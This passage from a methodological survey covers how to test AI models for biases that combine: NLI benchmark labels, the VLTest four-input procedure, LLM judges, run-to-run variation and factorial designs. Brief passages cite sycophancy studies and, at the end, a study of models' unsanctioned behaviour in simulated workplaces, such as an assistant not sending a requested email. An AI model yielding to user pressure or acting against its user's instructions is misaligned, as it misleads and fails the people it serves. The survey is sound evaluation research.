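The earlier version of the paper proposed a method for correcting several biases at once. It measures how much each bias shifts the model's answer probabilities on average, assumes that the joint shift is a weighted sum of the separate ones, and subtracts that sum. On the first version of the benchmark, this raised GPT-4o from 49.1% to 58.9% and Qwen3-8B from 34.2% to 54.8%. These gains don't establish that the biases add, because any correction that makes "entailment" less likely should help on these items. A simpler method that subtracts the model's average lean over a batch of questions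 brought GPT-4o to 57.8%. *CogBias* (2026) reduced single biases by steering a model's internal activations and left reducing several at once to future research.

### Whether "neutral" is the correct answer

The neutral labels are correct only if "he" could refer to someone other than Alex. Most readers would assume "he" is Alex, since nobody else has been mentioned, and conclude that Alex is a man. On that reading, the premise entails the hypothesis.

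Researchers have long known that labels in this task depend on such assumptions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced MNLI, discusses a pair in which one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, and otherwise the right label is "neutral". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced the similar dataset SNLI, dealt with the problem by having people write both sentences about the same scene. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that most large datasets assume the two sentences concern the same people and events, and under that assumption "he" refers to Alex.

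Chen and colleagues built a benchmark without the convention and added a fourth label, "ambiguous", for pairs whose answer depends on who or what a word refers to. The answer to one such pair depends on whether "he" is the film director Sabbir Khan. The item about Alex would also be ambiguous by their definition, and they don't expect models to do well on such items. Sun and colleagues ask only which of the three labels fits, so their prompt gives no guidance.

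A model that always takes "he" to be the named person will answer "entailment" on all 2,000 neutral items, since their phrases come from the entailment pairs. If it gets the other 4,000 items right, it scores 66.7%. No model in the study scored higher than that with five biases. A model that read every "he" this way would match Claude Opus 4.7's best score of 63.4% by answering 95% of the other items correctly, and GPT-5.1's 57.1% by answering 86% of them correctly.

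So the disputed label could account for most of the errors, but not all. Even if GPT-5.1 got every neutral item wrong, it must also have missed at least 14% of the others, and the higher error rate on contradiction items is consistent with a real bias towards "entailment". But the contradiction items also differ in ways that could cause errors without such a bias. In one, Avery says that he will organize holiday meals only if 30 boxes of food arrive by a deadline, and 11 arrive. The hypothesis is that he "perhaps organized holiday meals" after delivering 30 boxes in time. The model has to follow a condition and compare numbers, which the entailment items don't require. The speculative word "perhaps" also weakens the hypothesis, which makes it harder to contradict.

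The occupation test on GPT-5.1 has a similar flaw. In the paper's example from the test, a nanny makes a face "as she sits" in front of a pizza, and a second sentence says the man did so. Sun and colleagues label the pair neutral because they say the premise gives no gender, but the word "she" shows that the nanny is female. A model that answers "contradiction" may have read the premise correctly.

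Rewording the hypothesis could keep the stereotype and remove the dispute. If the hypothesis were "Alex is a man who probably patrols the city", "neutral" would clearly be right, because the premise doesn't specify Alex's sex. The test could also keep "he" and change the occupation. A model that takes "he" to mean Alex will answer "entailment" whether Alex is a constable or a nurse, but one that relies on the stereotype should change its answer.

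### Whether the extra biases caused the drop

The three-bias and five-bias sets contain different sentences, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the number of biases, even with perfect labels. HANS, the single-bias dataset that Sun and colleagues use as a reference point, differs even more, because other researchers wrote it for another purpose and it covers only word overlap. MB-Ben also has no matched versions of its items with individual biases removed, so it can't show that several biases jointly caused any of the errors.

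One bias may cause most of the errors. In the occupation test, GPT-5.1 answered "neutral" only 6.3% of the time although a third of the items had that label, so it got at least 81% of the neutral items wrong. If the same thing happens in MB-Ben, the occupation feature alone is enough to cause most errors on neutral items, and the other four biases contribute little.

The three-bias scores help but don't settle the question. To reach 87.9%, GPT-5.1 must have answered at least 63% of the neutral items correctly. If those items also depend on an unexplained "he", GPT-5.1 does not always take it to be the named person. Its much lower score with five biases then needs another explanation, such as the extra biases. But if the researchers drew the three features evenly, only 60% of the items carry the occupation bias, and the other 40% of neutral items may have undisputed labels. If they do, a model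 that reads "he" as the named person and is otherwise perfect would score 80% with three biases and 67% with five, losing 13 points without being biased. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 19 points and GPT-5.1 lost 31, so the disputed label would explain part of both drops.

### Biases that favour different answers

Sun and colleagues also tested two biases that favour different labels. High similarity in meaning favours "entailment" and low word overlap favours "neutral", and a good paraphrase has both features. They selected 6,000 SNLI pairs with only the first feature, 6,000 with only the second and 6,000 with both, again with balanced labels.

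| Model | Low overlap only | High similarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 71.5% | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 64.9% | 65.3% |

Both models did best when the two biases were present together, which is what partial cancellation would produce. However, the advantage over high similarity alone is less than one percentage point, within the sampling error of about 1.6 points either way. The advantage over low overlap alone is larger, at 2.8 and 4.1 points, but the sets contain different sentences, and paraphrases may be easier to judge. No set has neither bias, so we can't tell how much either bias lowers accuracy on its own. The result is a reasonable hint that opposing biases offset each other. If they do, repairing only one of them could make a model worse.

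### Other studies of biases in company

Only some of the recent studies that appear to test combined biases actually do. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) did combine two. It used questions that test a model for one of nine biases by comparing its answers to a neutral and a slanted wording. Before each question, it placed a message in which the user showed one of the same nine biases, and it tried all 81 pairings on eight older models. It used three models, one of them also among the eight tested, to check that each message expressed the intended bias more strongly than any of the others. Failing this check was the most common reason for rejecting a message, which suggests that text carrying exactly one bias is hard to write.

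They also ran every question with no earlier message and with an unbiased one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average bias score was 0.350 without a message, 0.436 after an unbiased message and 0.401 after a biased one. Having a message raised the score, and the bias in the message lowered it slightly. Without the unbiased message for comparison, the rise from 0.350 to 0.401 would suggest that biased users make the model more biased. An unbiased message raised the score in seven of the eight models. Replacing it with a biased one lowered the score in six, although in one of those the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

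The difference between the last two conditions is the interaction between the slanted wording and the user's bias. It was mostly small and negative. The main exception was the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take), which tended to grow stronger after a biased message of any kind. A user who showed a given bias was no more likely to bring it out in the model than a user who showed a different one. But the study averaged the size of the bias score regardless of its direction, so answers that only became less steady would count as more biased. It also didn't look for joint failures.

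RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a University of Toronto study that tested biases one at a time, not in combination. Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues gave ten models 400 multiple-choice questions, half of them with images. They asked each question plainly and then with one of three misleading additions: a confident statement in the style of an expert, a hint that the more sophisticated answer was better, or a striking but misleading fact.

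| Prompt | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Hint towards the sophisticated answer | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Each question had four options, so random guessing would have scored 25%. All three scores on image questions are below that, so the additions steered the models towards wrong answers rather than just making their answers random. The larger drop on image questions also fits the threshold model, since these questions were already harder for the models.

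These are four of the eight possible combinations of the three additions, and the missing four each contain two or more. A radiologist could easily write a prompt with several additions by accident, for instance by stating a confident opinion and mentioning a striking but irrelevant finding. Dietrich and colleagues' questions would suit a combined test well because each already appears in plain and biased versions. The tester would only need to check that the misleading facts don't change the correct answer.

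## Testing two biases with four matched inputs

The smallest test that can attribute an error to a combination of two changes uses four inputs: the original, one version with each change alone, and one with both. If the model is right on the first three and wrong on the fourth, and all four have the same correct answer, the error is a joint failure. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose an item that the model answers correctly.
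2. Make each change once and save the result, so that the joint input contains exactly the same changes as the single ones.
3. Run the two single inputs. If the model gets either wrong, that change is enough to cause an error by itself, and the pair can't produce a joint failure.
4. Run the joint input.
5. Check that all four inputs have the same correct answer, without looking at the model's answers.
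6. Repeat the calls if the model's answers vary from one call to the next.
7. Record the model's scores, if they are available, to see whether the two effects simply add up.

Duan and colleagues automated these steps in VLTest, which tests models that take an image and text as input. Their main experiment covered three tasks: deciding whether a caption matches an image, deciding whether a statement about two images is true, and answering a question about an image. They tested two models on each task, with 100 items per model.

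### How VLTest builds the four inputs

VLTest edits images with VQGAN, a neural network that compresses a picture into a 32-by-32 grid of codes and can turn the grid back into a picture. There are 8,192 possible codes, and each roughly corresponds to a small visual pattern. VLTest replaces each of the 15 most common codes in the image with another code wherever it appears, then decodes the new grid. It makes several versions of each image, with replacements ranging from the most similar codes to the least similar, which change the image most.

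VLTest changes a text by first having a paraphrasing model write five versions of it. A second model then suggests substitutes for up to five words in each version, leaving names and numbers unchanged, and VLTest keeps the results closest in meaning to the original. Filters keep only edited texts that entail the original and are entailed by it, and they discard edited images that differ too much from the original. Before filtering, 78.8% of the edited texts and 86.5% of the edited images kept the correct answer. After filtering, the shares rose to 93.1% and 95.4%.

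In one of the paper's examples, the question "What color are the donuts?" became "Which color do these donuts have?", and the image edit shifted the donuts' shading. The model answered "brown" to the original and to each change alone, but "yellow" to both changes together.

Passing an image through VQGAN can alter colours, counts or lettering even without an edit. If the text-only input used the original photograph and the joint input used a decoded one, the two would differ in any compression damage as well as in the edit, and the damage alone might cause the error. Duan and colleagues therefore decode the unedited image too, and use that reconstruction in the original and text-only inputs. They found that reconstruction alone changed the models' outputs on 4% to 9% of the items, so the precaution matters. It also changed the correct answer for 2% to 6% of the items they sampled, and they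 dropped those.

Text-only tests have a similar problem, because adding a biased sentence also makes the prompt longer. Buecheler and colleagues solve this by replacing absent cues with neutral sentences, so that each sentence's own effect cancels out of the interaction estimate. The single inputs should also contain the same amount of each bias as the joint input. In Yan and colleagues' study of hints about a user's identity, the combined conversation contained exactly the same hints as the single-hint conversations.

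Almost any edit can change some answers, however. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tool-use tasks in four harmless rewordings, such as one that put neutral labels around the request. Each model's accuracy varied by two percentage points or less, but the set of tasks it passed changed. The paper's figures imply that switching between rewordings changed the outcome of up to about 4% of runs. A joint failure therefore shows only that two particular edits caused an error together. To attribute the error to the biases behind the edits, the tester needs several versions of each biased input, or a comparison with neutral edits of the same size.

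### Checking that the correct answer has not changed

Suppose a photograph shows a dark blue car and the caption reads "a blue car". The caption stays true if the tester lightens the car, or if the tester changes the caption to "a navy car" and leaves the car dark. With both edits, the caption names the wrong colour, so a model that answers "no match" is right. Checking the inputs with one edit would not reveal this, so the tester also has to check the input with both.

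VLTest assigns this check to a judge, Llama-4-Maverick, which is from a different model family than any of the tested models. In the first of two calls, the judge receives the original item with its correct answer, and the edited item. It decides whether the edited item has the same correct answer, has a different one or makes no sense. This call leaves out the tested model's output, so a plausible wrong answer can't affect the decision. The second call includes the output, and the judge decides whether it is correct, allowing for synonyms. The judge can abstain in either call.

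Across single and joint inputs, the models gave 148,314 outputs that didn't match the reference answers. The judge confirmed 81.7% of them as errors. In another 14.8% the correct answer had changed, in 2.1% the input was invalid or the judge abstained, and in 1.4% the output was right but worded differently. A tester who only counted changed outputs would have reported all 148,314 as errors.

The test for a joint failure is stricter. All three edited inputs must keep the original's correct answer, and the model must be right on both single inputs and wrong on the joint one. Of the 110,152 joint inputs with a non-matching output, 77.5% passed this test. Most of the 22.5% that failed were rejected when the joint input itself was checked (19.7% of the total). In 8.3% of the total, the two edits changed the correct answer only when combined, as with the navy car.

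Checking the single inputs led to only another 2.8% of rejections, but most of the benefit of the single runs came earlier, before the judge was used. VLTest first tests up to 500 image edits and 500 text edits alone, then starts with combinations of edits that the model got right. Every joint input in the main experiment came from such a combination. In a version that ignored the single results when choosing combinations, about 15% of the joint calls went to pairs in which at least one edit had already produced a non-matching answer.

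### How far to trust the judge

Nine graduate students checked samples of the judge's decisions. Two of them labelled each input independently, deciding the correct answer before they saw the model's output, and a third settled disagreements. The students agreed with the judge on 92.3% of the sampled joint failures in caption matching, 89.5% in judging statements and 94.6% in answering questions. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 cases, so the uncertainty is large. For judging statements, the 95% interval runs from 75% to 97%.

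The students also agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections they sampled. If these rates hold for the full counts, about 6,300 of the 85,390 reported joint failures were mistakes, and the judge wrongly rejected between 1,200 and 3,700 real ones. The reported total is therefore probably a few percent too high.

In 3,101 of the joint cases, the judge contradicted itself by labeling a single input as keeping the original answer and then marking the model wrong for giving that answer. Single inputs accounted for about the same number of rejections in total, so those rejections are weak evidence that the models had failed on a single change.

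A judge's verdict can also vary from call to call. For each of 29 questions, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and setting the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero reduced the variation without removing it. Taking the majority of 11 votes was enough, on average, to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts on whether an edit changed the correct answer should usually be more stable, though borderline edits may still need several votes.

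People should check at least a sample. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had human assessors separately judge whether generated inputs were valid and whether they kept their labels, then used those judgements to grade automated checks. When time is limited, it makes sense to start with the cases where a single mistake matters most. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 joint failures, each the only one recorded for its question, and upheld 57. In four of the other 14, their automated grader had wrongly rejected the model's answer.

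### How many joint failures VLTest found

VLTest found between 91 and 197 joint failures per 1,000 joint calls, depending on the task and model, and at least one joint failure on 98.2% of the items. Two of the researchers classified 180 failures by hand, and 98 of these involved errors about which object had which property or how objects were arranged.

These rates come from a search, so they don't measure the risk to an ordinary user. VLTest tried up to 1,000 combinations of edits on each item, using only edits that the model had handled when each was applied alone.

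Duan and colleagues also tested four general-purpose models: two sizes of Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their rates were similar or higher, at 112 to 250 per 1,000. The results for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, the two commercial models, come from a much smaller search of 50 joint calls on each of 38 to 45 items per task.

### Measuring whether the two effects add up

Telling an interaction from simple addition requires the margins. Let m₀ be the margin on the original input, m_A and m_B the margins with one change, and m_AB the margin with both. Change A shifts the margin by m_A − m₀, and change B shifts it by m_B − m₀. If the effects add, the joint margin should be

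m₀ + (m_A − m₀) + (m_B − m₀) = m_A + m_B − m₀

The *margin contrast* is the observed joint margin minus this prediction:

contrast = m_AB − m_A − m_B + m₀

The contrast also equals (m_AB − m_B) − (m_A − m₀), the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent. A negative contrast means the two changes do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, and a positive one means they do less.

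Duan and colleagues compute the margin as the log-probability of the correct answer minus the log-probability of the wrong answer that the model gave to the joint input. All four margins have to use this same wrong answer, even though the model didn't choose it for the first three inputs. Otherwise they would measure different things.

In two invented examples, a model has to say what colour a bus is. The correct answer is "red", and the model answers "orange" when the tester both changes the image and rewords the question. The table gives the probabilities of "red" and "orange", followed by the margin.

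| Input | First example | Margin | Second example | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90%, 5% | 2.89 | 90%, 5% | 2.89 |
| Image changed | 70%, 25% | 1.03 | 85%, 10% | 2.14 |
| Question reworded | 75%, 20% | 1.32 | 80%, 16% | 1.61 |
| Both | 40%, 55% | −0.32 | 40%, 55% | −0.32 |
| Additive prediction | | −0.54 | | 0.86 |
| Contrast | | 0.22 | | −1.18 |

In the first example, the image edit lowers the margin by 1.86 and the rewording lowers it by 1.57. The sum, 3.43, exceeds the original margin of 2.89, so adding the separate effects predicts the error. In the second example, adding them predicts a margin of 0.86 and a correct answer. The model fails because the image edit lowers the margin by 1.93 with the reworded question, compared with only 0.75 with the original one.

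Duan and colleagues classify a joint failure as an interaction if the additive prediction is above zero, and as additive otherwise. "Additive" therefore means that adding the separate effects is enough to predict the error. The effects need not add exactly, and in the first example the combined effect is slightly smaller than their sum.

### What the 16.5% figure covers

By this rule, 13,999 (16.5%) of the 84,768 joint failures that Duan and colleagues could classify were interactions. The share ranged from 13.8% for PaliGemma answering questions to 22.6% for ViLT judging statements. All of these failures come from the main experiment, in which each model had been trained for its task. This classification doesn't cover Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini or Gemini.

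The two changes rarely reinforced each other. The median contrast was 0.124, and three quarters of the contrasts were above 0.049. So in at least three quarters of the joint failures, the combined effect of the two changes was slightly less harmful than the sum of their separate effects, but still enough to cause an error.

Small edits to an image and a question can shift a model's margin almost independently, even when the model must combine the two to answer at all. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, replaced a model's predictions with the closest ones that could come from adding an image score to a text score. On two question-answering datasets, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% and from 60.3% to 41.0%, so the model needed interactions between image and text to find the answers.

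The split also depends on adding effects in log-probabilities. If the tester used plain probabilities in the first example, the margins would be 0.85 for the original and 0.45 and 0.55 for the single changes. The prediction would be 0.15, so the same failure would count as an interaction. The cutoff at zero also gives predictions of 0.01 and −0.01 different labels. Testers should report the size of the contrast as well as the label.

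The large number of failures makes the percentage look more precise than it is. The failures come from 100 items per model, an average of about 142 per item, and many share the same image edit or rewording. The total also gives more weight to items that fail often.

Two biases in the same text may combine differently from an image edit and a rewording, because they may act through the same part of the model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied four kinds of misleading cue in multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. In three models, resetting eight attention heads, which move information between parts of the prompt, to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cues had changed. Cues that share a mechanism might compete or reinforce each other, so a tester should measure the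 contrast for them rather than assume that the 16.5% applies.

### Items near the decision boundary

Two changes can together cause an error only if they reduce the margin by more than its starting value. A collection of joint failures will therefore contain many items that the model barely got right before the changes.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested a single influence, a user's polite disagreement, on models' verdicts about 240 short moral stories. They isolated its effect by replaying each conversation without the disagreement. The effect was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers were divided than on stories where they all agreed. However, the stories with unanimous answers were so numerous that they still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that the disagreement moved most. Testing only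 stories that divide a model's answers would therefore miss much of the problem.

Starting margins also complicate comparisons between models. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez et al., 2026) splits the difference between two models' margins under pressure into the difference in their starting margins and the difference in how far the pressure moves them. VLTest found 20% to 29% fewer joint failures in the larger Qwen3-VL model than in the smaller one, and either component could be responsible. The two models were also tested on different items, because VLTest uses only items that the model under test answers correctly.

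A fairer comparison uses items that both models get right and groups them by starting margin, which is the correct answer's initial lead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) does this for user suggestions. It uses five groups and reports, within each one, how far the suggestions shifted the margin and what share of answers changed. The same method would work for comparing pairs of biases.

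### Answers that change by chance

A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests at that setting produced 80 different texts. The variation affects close decisions most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant differences between runs for words with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible ones for probabilities near 0 or 1.

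Chance alone can produce the pattern of a joint failure. Suppose a model gets an item wrong on 10% of calls, whatever the tester changes. With one call per input, the probability of three right answers followed by a wrong one is 0.9³ × 0.1, or 7.3%.

For the two commercial models, VLTest therefore runs the original and every other input involved in a suspected failure five more times. An input counts as right or wrong based on the majority of its five new answers. The vote excludes the first answers because VLTest selected the joint one for being wrong, and including it would bias the result. In the example, the pattern would appear by chance in the five new calls per input 0.8% of the time, and in both the first calls and the new ones less than 0.1% of the time.

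Voting works much less well for items near the boundary. If the model is wrong on 40% of calls, a single call per input shows the pattern 8.6% of the time, and a majority of five shows it 10.1% of the time. Requiring the pattern in both rounds lowers the probability to 0.9%, but a search over many combinations has many chances to find one that meets this requirement. For such items it is better to make more calls, report the error rate for all four inputs, and test whether the joint rate is higher than the others. In Duan and colleagues' tests of the commercial models, between 2.3% and 4.7% of items showed some variation.

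The tester also needs to sample the original answer more than once. If a model usually gets an item wrong but happens to be right when the tester selects it, a later error may only be a return to its usual answer. Huang and Zhang saw this when they replayed conversations containing a model's less common verdict. Nine of ten models dropped that verdict far more often after a follow-up message than with the message deleted, almost regardless of the message's content.

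A model's answers can change between runs even if it always chooses the most probable word. Wan and Wang ran two Qwen models this way, then repeated every joint failure with requests sent one at a time instead of in batches. The models failed again on about 90% of the joint inputs. In 84% to 86% of all repeated cases, they failed again and still answered the other three inputs correctly, so about one in seven no longer met the full definition of a joint failure.

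They also repeated an equal number of joint inputs that the models had answered correctly on the same questions, and only 0.3% to 0.6% of those failed the second time. But correct answers outnumbered failures on these questions by more than 50 to one, so a complete second run would probably add at least as many new failures as it removed. The total number of failures is therefore more dependable than the list of individual failures.

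## Running factorial experiments on many factors

Four matched inputs are enough to test one pair of biases on one item. A tester who suspects twelve biases has 66 pairs to consider, and running a separate experiment for each pair would waste most of the effort. A factorial experiment varies all the factors together, so every response helps measure every effect.

### Full and fractional designs

A *full factorial design* runs every combination of levels. Three on/off factors, A, B and C, have eight combinations, which are enough to measure three main effects, three interactions between pairs and one interaction among all three. To find A's main effect, the tester compares the four runs that have A on to the four that have it off. The tester can use the same eight runs to find the main effects of B and C.

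Testing all 4,096 combinations of twelve on/off factors mostly yields information that few testers want. Of the 4,095 effects that the full design can measure, 3,797 are interactions among four or more factors.

A *fractional factorial design* runs a carefully chosen subset of all the factor combinations. For three factors, one half of the full set is 000, 011, 101 and 110, where the digits show whether A, B and C are off (0) or on (1). Testing one factor at a time would also take four runs, but each estimate would use only two of them. The half design uses all four for each estimate, comparing the two runs with the factor on to the two with it off, which halves the variance.

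Running only four of the eight combinations causes *aliasing*, which means that the design can't separate two different effects. B and C are at the same level in the runs with A off (000 and 011) and at different levels in the runs with A on (101 and 110). Comparing A on with A off therefore also compares runs where B and C differ with runs where they match, and the second comparison is how a tester measures the interaction between B and C.

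The table shows the error rates of two invented models. The half design includes only the first four rows.

| A, B, C | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 30% | 30% |
| 011 | 70% | 70% |
| 101 | 30% | 30% |
| 110 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 10% | 30% |
| 010 | 50% | 30% |
| 001 | 50% | 30% |
| 111 | 50% | 70% |

In model X, the effects add. A lowers the error rate by 20 percentage points, and B and C each raise it by 20. In model Y, A has no effect, and B and C are harmless separately but raise the error rate by 40 points together. The half design gives identical results for both models. Its estimate for A is A's main effect minus half the interaction between B and C. This is −20 − 0 = −20 for model X and 0 − 40/2 = −20 for model Y. A tester who ignored interactions would conclude that A protects model Y from errors and would miss the compound failure. The estimates for B and C have the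 same problem, because B is aliased with the interaction of A and C, and C with the interaction of A and B.

With more factors, the tester can choose how much aliasing to accept. For twelve on/off factors, the main options are:

| Design | Combinations | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 13 | Each factor's effect while the others are off |
| Small fraction | 16 | Main effects, if there are no interactions |
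| Medium fraction | 32 | Main effects, even if pairs interact, but not which pairs |
| Large fraction | 256 | Main effects and all 66 pairwise interactions, if higher interactions are negligible |
| Full factorial | 4,096 | Every effect |

The small fraction is a poor choice for studying compound failures because using it means assuming that interactions between factors are negligible, and the tester is looking for those interactions. The medium fraction can show that some pair of factors interacts, and the tester can then run the missing combinations to find out which pair.

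Aliasing also happens by accident, when people assemble a test set without planning its factors. *Statistical Bias in Bias Benchmark Design* (Powers, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social stereotypes. The BBQ paper reported bias against African Americans, but more than half of the nearly 2,000 prompts about them had male subjects, and the analysis did not include gender as a factor. Some of the measured effect of race could therefore be an effect of gender, or of the two together. Powers and colleagues also criticized *SocialStigmaQA* (2023), a benchmark of roughly 10,000 prompts about 93 stigmas, because each question template has a fixed answer that counts as biased. If a model tends to say "yes" to a template for some other reason, the results can't distinguish that tendency from prejudice.

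### Drawing factor levels at random

A tester can draw each factor's level at random for every response instead of choosing combinations in advance. This is convenient when factors have many levels or when nobody knows which interactions will matter. No effect is permanently aliased with another, and any chance overlap shrinks as the number of responses grows. The tester can also stop at any point and still have a usable experiment.

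However, random drawing produces few responses with rare combinations. If two factors are each on half the time, both are on in a quarter of the responses. If each is on 5% of the time, both are on in only 0.25%. Random drawing is therefore good for estimating main effects and pairwise interactions, but not for making sure that a particular combination of several factors occurs, for which covering arrays are better.

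Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured how much random sampling helps when the budget is small. They tested how often models endorse stereotypes, using 360 prompt templates and 200 statements, or 72,000 combinations per model. They then simulated 10,000 audits limited to 200 of each model's responses. Audits that used one template for all 200 statements missed the model's overall score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Audits that drew 200 combinations at random missed it by 1.9 points, and a more careful design that covered every type of prompt missed it by 1.75. The improvement came almost entirely from spreading the responses across templates. However, the test measured error in average scores, and 200 responses would provide very little information about interactions.

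### Regression with and without interactions

A regression estimates all the effects together. For errors, the usual choice is *logistic regression*, which adds effects in log-odds. With two biases and no interaction, it is

log-odds of an error = b₀ + b_A·A + b_B·B

where A and B are 1 when the bias is present and 0 when it is absent. To allow an interaction, the tester adds a term that is zero unless both are present:

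log-odds of an error = b₀ + b_A·A + b_B·B + b_AB·A·B

In the earlier example, where the error rates are 2%, 5%, 6% and 12%, b₀ is −3.89, b_A is 0.95, b_B is 1.14 and b_AB is −0.19. The regression without the interaction term fits nearly as well. With equal numbers of responses in the four cells, its fitted rates are 2.2%, 4.8%, 5.8% and 12.2%.

The simpler regression, which has no interaction term, can mislead badly when the biases matter only in combination. Suppose the error rate is 2% with neither bias, 2% with either one alone and 20% with both. The regression can't fit this pattern, so it attributes part of the joint effect to each bias. Its fitted rates are 0.6% with neither bias, 3.4% with either one alone and 18.6% with both. Its coefficients imply that each bias multiplies the odds of an error by about six, although neither has any effect alone. A main-effects regression can thus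 identify the biases involved in a compound failure without showing that they raise the error rate only when both are present.

Adding a term for every pair of factors makes the regression much larger. With twelve on/off factors, the baseline and main effects require 13 coefficients, and the 66 pairs bring the total to 79.

The regression also has to allow for differences between test items and between models. Some items are harder than others, and several responses to one item usually resemble each other more than responses to different items do. The standard solution is a *mixed-effects* regression, which adds one amount for each item and another for each model:

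log-odds of an error = b₀ + b_A·A + b_B·B + b_AB·A·B + u_item + v_model

This allows for different starting points, but it still assumes that the biases have the same effects across all items and models. If the tester wants to draw conclusions about new items or new models, the analysis should let the effects vary too, including the interaction. Two biases might reinforce each other on some items and cancel on others, and a single b_AB would average the two cases.

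An analysis by Gan and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. They asked eight models about 40 stereotype statements, either in three equivalent wordings or in three identical calls. On average, answers changed in 10.5% of the model–statement pairs with different wordings and 6.3% with identical calls. Treating the 320 pairs as independent gave a 95% interval for the difference of 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. Treating both models and statements as sources of variation widened the interval to −2.4 to 11.1, which includes zero. The results therefore support the claim that rewording mattered more than repetition for these models and statements, but not that it does in general.

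### How many responses an interaction needs

Interactions take far more data than main effects. In the example, the interaction in error rates is 12 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 3 percentage points. Each of the four rates has its own sampling error, and all four errors add to the uncertainty of the result. With n independent responses per cell, the variance of each rate is p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the interaction is

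√[(0.0196 + 0.0475 + 0.0564 + 0.1056) / n] = √(0.2291 / n)

The usual standard is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To meet it, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. That gives

n = 2.8² × 0.2291 / 0.03² ≈ 2,000

responses per cell, or 8,000 in total. Bias A's main effect, which is 4.5 points averaged over the settings of B, would need only about 220 per cell. Part of the difference comes from the interaction being smaller, and the rest from its standard error being twice as large. An interaction half the size would need about four times as many responses.

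The sample size needed also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the same four rates depart from additivity by 0.19, and detecting that would take about 22,000 responses per cell. A tester with 2,000 per cell could therefore show that the biases cause extra errors together, but couldn't say much about whether they interact in log-odds.

When a small experiment detects no interaction, people can easily mistake that result for evidence that none exists. With 500 responses per cell, the chance of detecting the three-point interaction is only 29%. Helzner (2026) reports such a result clearly in *Factorial Synthesis*. He compared how raising the temperature setting affected the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two decision tasks. For each model and task, he measured the slope of sensitivity to expected utility as temperature rose, and the four slopes lay between −4 and −48. The estimated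 interaction between model and task was only −2, but its 90% interval ran from −88 to 79. Helzner concluded that the data were uninformative about the interaction's size and even its direction.

Using matched items, where each item appears in all four versions, can considerably reduce the number of responses needed. The tester calculates the interaction for each item and averages the results, so differences in difficulty between items largely cancel out. Suppose the model's answers are stable and adding a bias never corrects an error. If A and B cause errors on different questions, the whole interaction comes from the 3% of items that are joint failures, and roughly 250 items are enough. If B causes an error on every question where A does, about 780 are needed. With four responses per item, the total is between 1,000 and 3,100 responses instead of 8,000. The saving shrinks as the model's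 answers become more random.

Repeated calls on the same items can't replace more items. Suppose each cell had its own 100 items, with 20 calls per item. If responses to the same item had a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 responses in each cell would provide only about as much information as 300 independent ones. Matching items across cells removes much of this problem, but 100 items would still be a small sample of the ways two biases might combine.

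### Testing many pairs at once

A factorial experiment can test all pairs of factors with the same responses. If the tester randomly switches each of twelve factors on or off with equal probability, each pair divides the responses into four cells of about equal size. If each pair had error rates like those in the example, 8,000 independent responses would give 80% power for each of the 66 pairwise interactions. Testing each pair in a separate experiment would require 528,000 responses in total.

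Testing so many interactions also produces false findings. If none of the 66 pairs interacts, about three will still pass a 5% threshold on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 97%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping 80% power for each pair would then take about 4,500 responses per cell, or 18,000 in total, which is still far fewer than separate experiments would need. A tester can also name a few plausible pairs before collecting the data and treat any other interactions that appear as leads to check.

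Any check needs new items, because pairs stand out in the first experiment partly by chance. With 500 responses per cell, an estimate in the example would have to exceed about 4.2 percentage points to pass the 5% threshold, so every correct detection of the three-point interaction would overestimate it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's study

Järviniemi and colleagues used random drawing on a large scale in a study published in April 2026. They varied 12 factors in 11 simulated work environments and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They measured *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning actions people would disapprove of, rather than wrong answers. In one environment, for instance, an assistant failed to send an email its user had asked for. In another, a spam filter marked a genuine security alert as spam. The same design would work for errors caused by biases.

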